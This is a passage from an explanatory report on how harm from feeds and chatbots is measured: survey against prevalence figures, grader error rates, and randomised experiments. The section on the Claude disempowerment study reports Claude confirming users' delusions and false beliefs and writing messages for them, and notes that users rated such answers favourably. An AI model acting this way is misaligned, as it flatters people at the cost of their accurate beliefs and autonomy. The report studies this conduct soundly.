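One of BEEF's results turned out to be wrong. In October 2021, Bejar emailed Mark Zuckerberg that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. In Bejar (2023), *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, a statement to the US Senate, the figure is 13%, because Instagram's researchers had corrected it. According to the notes in Bejar (2023), *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, the first figure was a share of those who had reported some bad experience, not of everyone in the age group. The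 slides support this explanation, because 54.1% of users aged 13 to 15 reported at least one bad experience, and 24.4% of 54.1% is 13%.

### Why the two kinds of figure differ

A prevalence of 0.1% and a survey result of 19% look contradictory, but much of the difference can come from what they count. Prevalence is a share of views, while the survey gives a share of people over a week. If 0.1% of views contain nudity and someone sees 210 posts a week, the chance of seeing nudity at least once is:

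1 − (1 − 0.001)^210 ≈ 19%

If a platform's prevalence is 0.1%, meaning that one in every 1,000 post views is of a post that breaks its rules, someone who sees 1,000 posts a week has a 63% chance of seeing at least one violation that week. This assumes that violations are spread evenly across users. If they all went to 5% of users, each of those users would see about 20 a week, but the prevalence would still be 0.1%. A platform that publishes only its prevalence therefore doesn't reveal how violations are distributed among users.

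The second reason is that many upsetting things don't break the rules. Bejar testified that, at Facebook before 2015, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not violate company policy. In half of the cases teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to outsiders. In the email to Zuckerberg, Bejar wrote that a stranger had told his 16-year-old daughter to "get back to the kitchen" after she posted about cars. The comment upset her but was far from breaking any rule.

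Meta's prevalence figures also leave out bad experiences in private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. In the BEEF survey, 68.6% of people who had received unwanted sexual advances said this happened in direct messages.

Surveys have errors of their own. People may misremember when something happened. Instagram let people answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" because otherwise some would count older events as recent. Those who have had a bad experience may also be more willing to answer. And people disagree about what counts as nudity or bullying, which matters less when estimating how many people were upset than when estimating how many posts broke a rule.

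Counting users' complaints would miss most of these experiences. According to Bejar's email, only 1% of people with a bad experience reported it, and 2% of those reports led Instagram to remove the content. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports.

A well-designed survey is probably the better starting point for estimating harm to teenagers, because it counts people and includes private messages. But it still measures whether something unpleasant happened, not whether it led to a setback such as lost sleep, fear of going to school or self-harm.

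### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

For chatbots, the usual unit is a message, a conversation or a user. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress or dependence. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so even tiny shares correspond to many people:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, out of 800 million |
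|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The numbers of users can't be added together, because some show more than one sign. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

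The yearly share can't be calculated from the weekly one either. It is also 0.07% if the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, but about 3.6% if they are different people each week.

All three signs describe the user, so they show how many people in a vulnerable state use ChatGPT but not how it answers them. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of answers that fell short of its standards in such conversations by 65% to 80%. But OpenAI doesn't give the rate before or after, so the number of these answers is unknown.

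In OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm, 91% of the updated model's answers met the company's standards. The remaining 9% does not apply to the 1.2 million people in the table, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who rated whether answers were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

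### When most flags are false alarms

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates, because the signs are so rare. A grader can miss real cases or wrongly flag others. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag.

Suppose that 0.07% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million users:

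| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Show signs | 700 | 630 |
| Don't show signs | 999,300 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,629 |

The company would report a prevalence of about 0.16%, more than twice the true figure. Only 630 of the 1,629 flags, or 39%, would be correct. If researchers read the flagged conversations to learn how the chatbot treats people with psychosis or mania, about six in ten of those conversations would be from people with neither condition.

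These error rates are invented, and OpenAI doesn't publish its own. A grader with a specificity of 99.9% would flag about 0.1% of users even if nobody showed any signs. To get 0.07%, OpenAI must have used a grader with a specificity above 99.93% or corrected the result.

Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true prevalence = (reported prevalence − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

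The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 0.1% here. The formula gives (0.163% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.07%, as expected.

The false-positive rate is hard to estimate precisely enough. Suppose experts check the grader on 10,000 users who show no signs, and it wrongly flags ten of them. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate then runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. At the lower end, the corrected prevalence is 0.13%. At the upper end, it is below zero, so false alarms could account for every flag. To estimate the false-positive rate to within a fifth of its value, the experts would have to check about 96,000 users who show no signs.

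Pinterest usually doesn't apply the correction. Dobi and colleagues prefer to keep the main figure simple and monitor the grader's error rates separately. The uncorrected figure is reasonable for spotting trends, as long as the error rates stay the same, but it is hard to trust as an estimate of how common a rare behaviour is.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

OpenAI counted users in distress. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what happened between users and the chatbot and, in some cases, what the users did next. They analysed a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

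The study is about disempowerment, by which Sharma and colleagues mean that a person ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. A conversation rarely shows what someone's values are. They therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. It comes in three kinds, each rated as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases in a summary of the study:

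| Kind of potential | What a severe case looks like | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | A user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. In about 1 in 300 conversations, the user was severely vulnerable, such as being in an acute crisis. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with more vulnerable users.

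To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations instead of people. A small model first removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly possible, such as routine coding, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these and summarized groups of similar ones. In one group, Claude agreed with users who believed they were being stalked or watched, using words such as "CONFIRMED", and treated technical glitches as evidence. In another, it wrote romantic messages for users to send, with emojis and instructions on how long to wait before replying.

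The most common form of reality distortion was Claude agreeing with a false belief the user already held, and users often asked for that agreement. Claude seldom invented the belief. A test that checks only whether a chatbot volunteers false statements would miss many of these conversations.

#### Personal topics

The risk depended strongly on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. These percentages include moderate cases, so they can't be compared directly with the 1 in 1,300.

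An average over all conversations would therefore fall if more programmers started using Claude, even if nothing changed for people asking about their relationships. For the same reason, the rates may not hold for a chatbot whose users mostly want company. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if there were 100 million conversations a day, Claude's rate would mean about 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential. This is a useful indication of scale, but the rate may differ for other chatbots because they have different users and give different answers.

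#### How reliable the ratings are

The sample has 1.5 million conversations, so sampling error hardly matters, and the 95% interval for the rate of severe reality distortion potential is about 0.072% to 0.080%. The grader's errors matter far more. Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with one person's on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time.

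Moderate reality distortion potential was about five times as common as severe. If the grader rated one in five truly moderate cases as severe, those mistakes alone could produce about as many severe ratings as the study found. The grader may also have rated some severe cases too low, and in a separate check the first model wrongly removed about 12% of the moderate and severe cases. The 1 in 1,300 figure is best read as roughly one in a thousand, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

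#### Potential and actual harm

For conversations with moderate or severe potential, the grader also checked for signs that the user had been affected. It counted reality distortion as actual when someone seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. It counted action distortion as actual when, for example, someone had sent a message written by Claude and then regretted it, as did one user who wrote "it wasn't me".

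The grader found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). It found no actual value judgment distortion. By this count, actual distortion occurred in about 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and in about 2% of those with moderate or severe potential for action distortion.

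Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people can act on bad advice and never return to the chatbot to mention it. That is plausible, but the rates could also be too high. The researchers checked this part of the grader on only a handful of examples, and at such low rates a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations would noticeably inflate the results. The grader also couldn't confirm that users had done what they described, or that they wouldn't have done it without Claude.

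#### What users thought of these conversations

Users can give Claude's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions got a thumbs up more often than average, for each of the three. Approval was below average when there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, but above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

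This is a serious problem for any method that relies on users to notice harm. A survey of bad experiences, like Instagram's, would miss someone who is grateful to a chatbot for confirming a delusion. It could also affect training, if companies rewarded models for the answers people like. When Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, it did not clearly favour or discourage disempowering ones.

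In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The records don't show whether this happened because Claude changed, because the people who use it or rate conversations changed, or because users became more willing to discuss personal problems.

### Why prevalence is not attributable harm

OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms and emotional distress exist in every society, so any chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have some in crisis. If the base rate of psychosis among non-users is just as high, none of the 0.07% can be attributed to the chatbot. Researchers can't measure that base rate in the same way, because non-users leave no messages to read.

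Distressed people may also be more likely to use a chatbot. Someone who can't sleep, has nobody to talk to and can't get a therapist's appointment has more reason than most to open ChatGPT. Heavy users could then be more distressed than other people even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The same is true of feeds, where a teenager who is already thinking about self-harm may search for videos about it. Those views count towards prevalence even though the distress came first, and the videos may also make it worse.

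The chatbot may also help. If it harmed 1% of 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning and persuaded 3% to get help they would not otherwise have sought, 12,000 people would be harmed and 36,000 helped. If the percentages were reversed, 36,000 would be harmed and 12,000 helped. OpenAI would report 0.15% in both cases, because it counts the people who show the signs, not what happens to them afterwards.

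A rising prevalence can even be a good sign. If people come to trust a chatbot enough to mention suicidal thoughts they used to hide, the share of users who show such signs rises, and more of them could be directed to a crisis line. A falling prevalence could mean that fewer people are in distress or that they have learned to avoid words that trigger a warning. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how the same people would have fared without the chatbot, which a company can't learn from its chat logs.

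## Randomised experiments on recommendation feeds

A randomised experiment supplies the comparison that usage records lack. Suppose 20,000 people who use a feed agree to take part, and a coin toss decides whether each person keeps the feed or gives it up for a month. Those who already slept badly may have used the feed more than the others, but the coin toss doesn't depend on how anyone sleeps, so each group gets about the same share of bad sleepers. If 12% of the group with the feed sleep badly at the end of the month, compared with 10% of the group without it, the base rate is 10% and the other two percentage points are attributable to the feed. With 10,000 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.9 points.

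The difference between the groups estimates the effect step of the harm chain, averaged over everyone who took part. Researchers have to compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, even if some people don't follow their assignment. If researchers dropped everyone who reopened the app, the group without the feed would have too many people who had never cared much about the feed.

Some experiments switch the ranking, usually from the platform's algorithm to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. Others use a browser extension to reorder the posts before they appear on the screen, which doesn't require the platform's help. A few pay people to leave the platform. Leaving removes everything the platform provides, including contact with friends, so these experiments can't show whether the ranking caused the harm. Experiments that switch the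 ranking can test this, but they miss any harm that people would suffer under both rankings.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Some of the largest experiments took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with outside academics. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The change of feed had no significant effect on political knowledge or on affective polarization, which is how much more coldly people feel towards the opposing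 party than towards their own.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the amount of content 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. In another experiment, removing reshared posts made people slightly less informed about the news but no less polarized.

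"No significant effect" can mean that the effect is small or that the experiment was too imprecise to detect it. Cunningham (2023) points out that the margin of error for affective polarization in these three experiments was about ±0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). Affective polarization in the US rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, so 0.03 is roughly one year's rise. The experiments therefore rule out an average effect much larger than that after about six weeks, when the average survey took place.

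Iyer also describes an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election. Munger, in *Seeing like a newsfeed*, quotes the finding that leaving Facebook lowered a measure of votes for Donald Trump by 0.026 units. Chance alone would produce an effect that large only 1.5% of the time. After the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes, that figure rose to 7.6%, just above the 5% limit they had set in advance.

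An earlier experiment by Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for a month, which reduced an index of political polarization by 0.16 standard deviations. This result is often cited as evidence that Facebook polarizes its users, but Cunningham found that the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant without one of the index's seven questions. That question asked how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook could be expected to change people's answers to it, and those answers are weak evidence of whether they dislike the other party.

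### Emergency changes during the experiments

The three experiments that altered Facebook's feed ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. While they were running, around the start of November, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to the algorithm to make untrustworthy election news less visible. University College Dublin, where one of the study's critics works, reports that these changes reduced views of misinformation by at least 24% and that the algorithm went back to its earlier practice in March 2021.

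In a letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed that the emergency measures had reduced misinformation in the control group, which was still using the algorithm. Readers could therefore have wrongly concluded that Facebook's usual algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does.

Because assignment was random, the groups differed only in their feeds, and the experiment still correctly estimates the effect of a chronological feed compared with the algorithm Facebook was using that autumn. The letter casts doubt on whether that estimate applies to the algorithm Facebook used before November and after March.

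The letter doesn't show that the results for polarization would have been different in a normal month, because it deals with what people saw, not what they thought. The results might have been different, but outsiders can't tell because the exact effects and timing of most of the 63 changes are not public, according to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta’s break glass measures*.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

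The Facebook experiments only switched the algorithm off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching X's algorithm on as well as off. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could pay people to stay on one of them without involving the company. They randomly assigned each participant a feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 active US users completed the experiment.

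About a quarter of participants, 1,206 people, had been using the chronological feed. Among them, switching to the algorithmic feed shifted opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed.

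The other 3,759 participants had been using the algorithm, and switching it off did not move their opinions back. The estimated effect was 0.017 standard deviations, again in the conservative direction. Its P value implies a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, so a full reversal of 0.12 is very unlikely. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly affected partisanship or affective polarization.

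Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people began following them, so the activists' posts would also appear in their chronological feeds. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm came to contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Most X users had been on the algorithm long before the experiment, so when it was switched off, they still followed accounts they had started following because of it.

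The same mechanism could explain why switching off Facebook's algorithm had no detectable effect on attitudes. But people who choose a chronological feed may already differ from other users. On X they were slightly older, more educated and used the platform more. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the groups to match, but they couldn't rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger desire for control.

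The experiment shows that a feed can change what people think about current events. Becoming more conservative or more liberal is not a harm in itself, and the survey didn't measure whether the change harmed anyone.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only participants' exposure to hostile political posts, whereas switching from one ranking to another changes many things at once. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

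In one experiment with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Both ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the first three days were a baseline with no changes.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Compared with control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to the rise in US polarization over about three years. The estimates are imprecise, since the confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. 74% of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

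The two effects are about the same size, which is odd because the extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one experiment but raised it by only 23% in the other. If every hostile post had the same effect, the cut should have had about four times as large an effect as the increase. The extra posts may have been more noticeable than the ones people were used to, or the similarity may be a coincidence, given the wide intervals.

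### Reactions to single posts and short sessions

Researchers can also show the same person posts from two feeds. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) had 806 Twitter users rate tweets in February 2023. Each user rated ten tweets from the top of their usual feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The survey mixed the two sets in random order.

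Tweets from the engagement feed expressed more anger than those from the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17). Participants preferred the political tweets in their chronological feed to the ones Twitter had picked for them, even though engagement ranking is supposed to predict what people want. Everyone saw both sets, so the experiment measures how people felt just after reading a tweet and can't show whether the feeling lasted.

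In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video for some participants, and two did for the others.

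The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose but barely changed their opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, both in the same experiment. In the fourth experiment, videos that grew steadily more extreme changed opinions no more than videos that didn't.

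The average session lasted 23 minutes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that watching a few recommended videos in one sitting does not radicalise a typical viewer, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of watching every evening for two years.

### Mood and wellbeing

These experiments have focused more on political attitudes than on health, but two also measured how people felt. Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction and found that switching on X's algorithm raised dissatisfaction by 0.033 standard deviations, which could easily be chance (P = 0.34). That P value implies a confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.10, so the algorithm may have made people slightly more or less satisfied.

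An increase of 0.10 standard deviations could matter on a large platform. Suppose dissatisfaction follows a bell curve, and the 2.3% of people more than two standard deviations above the average are in serious trouble. If the feed made everyone 0.10 standard deviations more dissatisfied, that share would rise to 2.9%. With 100 million users, this would be about 600,000 more people. The experiment was too small to rule out such an increase, but it doesn't show that one occurred.

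In Piccardi and colleagues' experiments, people rated how angry or sad they felt from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed. Anger fell by about 5 points when the extension removed hostile posts and rose by about 5 when it added them. Sadness moved in the same directions by about 4 points. These changes were probably brief, because a survey the day after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions. But in that survey people reported how often they had felt each emotion over the past week, a coarser measure that might miss a small increase in anger every time someone opens the app.

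### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to disagree about whether feeds polarize people, but they changed different things and measured the results at different times:

| Experiment | Change | Attitudes measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms off | After about six weeks on average | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on | After seven weeks | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative, no change in affective polarization |
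| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm off | After seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts on X | The day after a week of changes | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Milli and colleagues | Engagement ranking instead of newest first on Twitter | Right after each tweet | 0.17 SD worse feelings about the other side |
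| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided recommendations on a copy of YouTube | Right after about 23 minutes | Almost none |

(SD stands for standard deviations.)

Piccardi and colleagues probably found an effect on affective polarization because they targeted the posts most likely to cause it. The Facebook experiments could have detected an effect equal to three years of the national trend. But a chronological feed on Facebook reduced uncivil posts while adding political and untrustworthy ones, and these changes may have had opposite effects on people's feelings.

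Timing could explain why Milli and colleagues' result differs from Guess and colleagues'. A hostile tweet can make someone dislike the other party for a minute without changing the answer they give in a survey weeks later.

The choice of outcome also matters, because most Americans have felt the same way about the two parties for years, whereas opinions about a new criminal investigation or a foreign war are easier to shift. The platform may matter too, because X's algorithm in 2023 favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. In the autumn of 2020, people were hearing about the election from many sources, so a change to one feed affected only a small part of the political news they got.

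These explanations are hard to separate because most of the experiments differ in several ways at once. The most informative comparison is within Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, which tested switching the algorithm on and switching it off on the same platform, in the same months and with the same questions. The people differed, however, because each switch could be tested only on those who had been using the other feed. The comparison still gives some reason to think that a null result from switching an algorithm off is weak evidence that the algorithm never had an effect.

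### When everyone else's feed stays the same

The experiments on real feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X changed the feeds of a small share of users and left everyone else's the same. The usual analysis assumes that one person's feed doesn't affect anyone else in the experiment. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and it is almost unavoidable on a social network. A person whose feed becomes calmer may post calmer things, which friends in the control group then read.

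Facebook measured a large effect of this kind in 2010, in an experiment with 61 million users that tested messages encouraging people to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and that another 280,000 voted because a close friend had received it. An analysis of only the people who got the message would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes. It could also have underestimated the direct effect, because extra votes by friends in the control group would have raised that group's turnout, which was the baseline for comparison.

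Creators also respond to a ranking, but only if it changes for a large part of their audience. In an invented example, an algorithm favours hostile posts. Creators have learned this, so 20% of the posts they write are hostile, and the algorithm raises the share in people's feeds to 22%. Each percentage point of hostile posts makes a user feel 0.2 degrees colder towards the other party.

Researchers then move 1% of users to a chronological feed. Creators keep writing as before, because 99% of their audience still has the algorithm. If the platform moved everyone, hostile posts would lose their advantage, and creators would cut them to 5%:

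| | Hostile posts written | Hostile posts seen | Effect on feelings towards the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the algorithm | 20% | 22% | 4.4 degrees colder |
| The 1% who switch | 20% | 20% | 4.0 degrees colder |
| Users if everyone switches | 5% | 5% | 1.0 degree colder |

The experiment compares the first two rows and finds a difference of 0.4 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect a difference of about 2 degrees, so an experiment like theirs would probably find no significant effect. The effect of switching the whole platform is the difference between the first and last rows, 3.4 degrees, which is more than eight times the 0.4 degrees found by the experiment.

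There is some evidence that creators respond to engagement, but how strongly is uncertain. Mummalaneni and colleagues (2026) randomly boosted some creators' posts and estimated that those who got more engagement as a result spent more time on the platform over the next two weeks.

Their experiment also shows how interference can make an effect look too large. Posts compete for the same places in a feed, so a boosted creator gains partly at the expense of others. The effect on that creator can be real, but if the platform boosted everyone equally, the ranking would not change.

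The Facebook experiments reduced each participant's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for six weeks, while the participant's friends and family kept their usual feeds. Cunningham's rough guess is that social media's total effect on polarization is 10 or 20 times as large as the effect in these experiments. If so, even the tiny effects that the experiments can't rule out would be compatible with social media having caused the whole rise in US polarization.

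Cunningham doubts that social media caused the rise in US polarization, for reasons unrelated to the experiments. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, many other countries with social media saw no similar rise, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the Americans who were least likely to be online. These are good reasons to doubt that social media is the main cause, but it could still be one of several.

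Researchers could reduce interference by switching whole towns or countries at once, so that most of a person's contacts switch too. But people in the same town influence one another, so 40 towns with 1,000 users each provide much less information than 40,000 unconnected people. Creators with a national audience would also have little reason to change what they post if only a few towns switched.

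### Small averages and badly affected minorities

Even without interference, an experiment estimates an average effect, in which improvements in some people offset harm to others. In the sleep example, a gap of two percentage points could mean that the feed ruined the sleep of 2% of people and helped nobody, or that it ruined the sleep of 5% and improved that of 3%. The experiment would produce the same results in both cases, because nobody can observe how a given person would have slept in the other group.

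A small average effect can also come from a large effect on a few people. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.03 standard deviations, as in the Facebook experiments. If a feed makes 1% of users worse off by two standard deviations and has no effect on the rest, the average changes by only 0.02 standard deviations. That change would probably not be statistically significant, although on a platform with 100 million users the feed would seriously harm a million people.

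This is a realistic concern because exposure is often very uneven. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, which linked survey answers to people's feeds, found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian disinformation accounts in 2016. If the average user had seen ten such posts, that 1% would have seen 700 each and everyone else about three. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, but a result for typical users is weak evidence about the most exposed 1%. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the extension moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down each person's feed, but the median was 22, so a minority of participants had far more of them than the rest.

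Researchers can find a badly affected minority if they know whom to look for. Suppose the 1% are people with a history of eating disorders, and the researchers ask about this before the experiment starts. Each group would have about 100 such people, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.28 standard deviations, so a change of two standard deviations would be obvious. If the researchers don't know whom to look for and search 40 subgroups instead, about two will show a "significant" effect by chance even if the feed affects nobody.

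Most of the published experiments are too small to reliably detect differences in effect between groups of people. The shift in opinion among X users seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. Liu and colleagues looked for differences by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but say they can't rule out a small, highly susceptible group.

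The people at greatest risk may never take part. In the 2020 experiment that removed reshared posts, only 1.3% of the Facebook users who saw the invitation agreed to participate, according to Iyer. The control group spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American user. Heavy users are a reasonable group to study if harm comes from heavy use, but all the participants were adults, so the experiment provides no data on the 13-year-olds parents worry about most.

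## Randomised experiments on chatbots

Interference is a smaller problem for chatbots than for feeds, because conversations are private and giving one person a different chatbot seldom changes what anyone else reads. Researchers can also change the chatbot itself, for example by making it warmer or more agreeable. It is harder to decide what the control group should do. They could use another chatbot, talk to a person or do something else, and this choice can determine whether the chatbot being tested looks harmful.

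### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (open-ended, personal or non-personal), which made nine conditions. The four outcomes were loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that resembles an addiction.

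The assigned condition had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned.

The trial had 981 people who completed it, or about 327 each in the text, neutral voice and engaging voice groups. With groups that size, the difference between any two has a margin of error of about ±0.15 standard deviations, before any adjustment for how people felt at the start. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations between voice and text would probably have been detected, but a difference of 0.1 could easily have been missed. Another 1,558 people enrolled but didn't finish, and the results exclude them even if some left because the chatbot was making them feel worse.

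Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is better suited to that question because some participants talked to Replika, a companion app, while the control group played word games.

#### Why heavy use may not be the cause

Fang and colleagues randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use it. As with usage records, people in distress may have used it more. Adjusting for their initial loneliness wouldn't rule this out. Suppose 200 of 1,000 participants go through a breakup in the second week, become lonelier and talk to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day instead of five. At the end of the month, the heavy users are lonelier than the rest, even if the chatbot had no effect or helped a little.

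The chatbot may also have caused some of the loneliness, for instance by taking up time people would have spent with friends. To find out, researchers would have to randomise how much people use it, perhaps by limiting half the participants to five minutes a day and asking the other half to use it for thirty.

#### Two summaries of one trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of its experimental conditions. The abstract of an earlier version, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness" and dependence compared with text chatbots, and that this advantage shrank with heavy use.

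The later summary is safer to rely on. The first version's regressions held daily usage time constant, although usage time differed between conditions. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking longer, comparing people with equal usage time leaves out that harm. It may also compare different sorts of people, because someone who types to a chatbot for 20 minutes a day may be unusually keen on it, while someone who talks to one for 20 minutes may not be.

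404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* still quotes the first summary's phrase about mitigating loneliness but omits that the comparison was with text, so a reader could take it to mean that chatbots are better than nothing.

### A chatbot or a stranger

The article is mainly about another trial. Li (2025) first described it in a thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, and published it with colleagues in 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini and was instructed to listen actively and show empathy.

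According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a stranger and by about 2% in both the chatbot group and the journal group. The chatbot improved students' mood after a conversation, but this didn't make them less lonely two weeks later.

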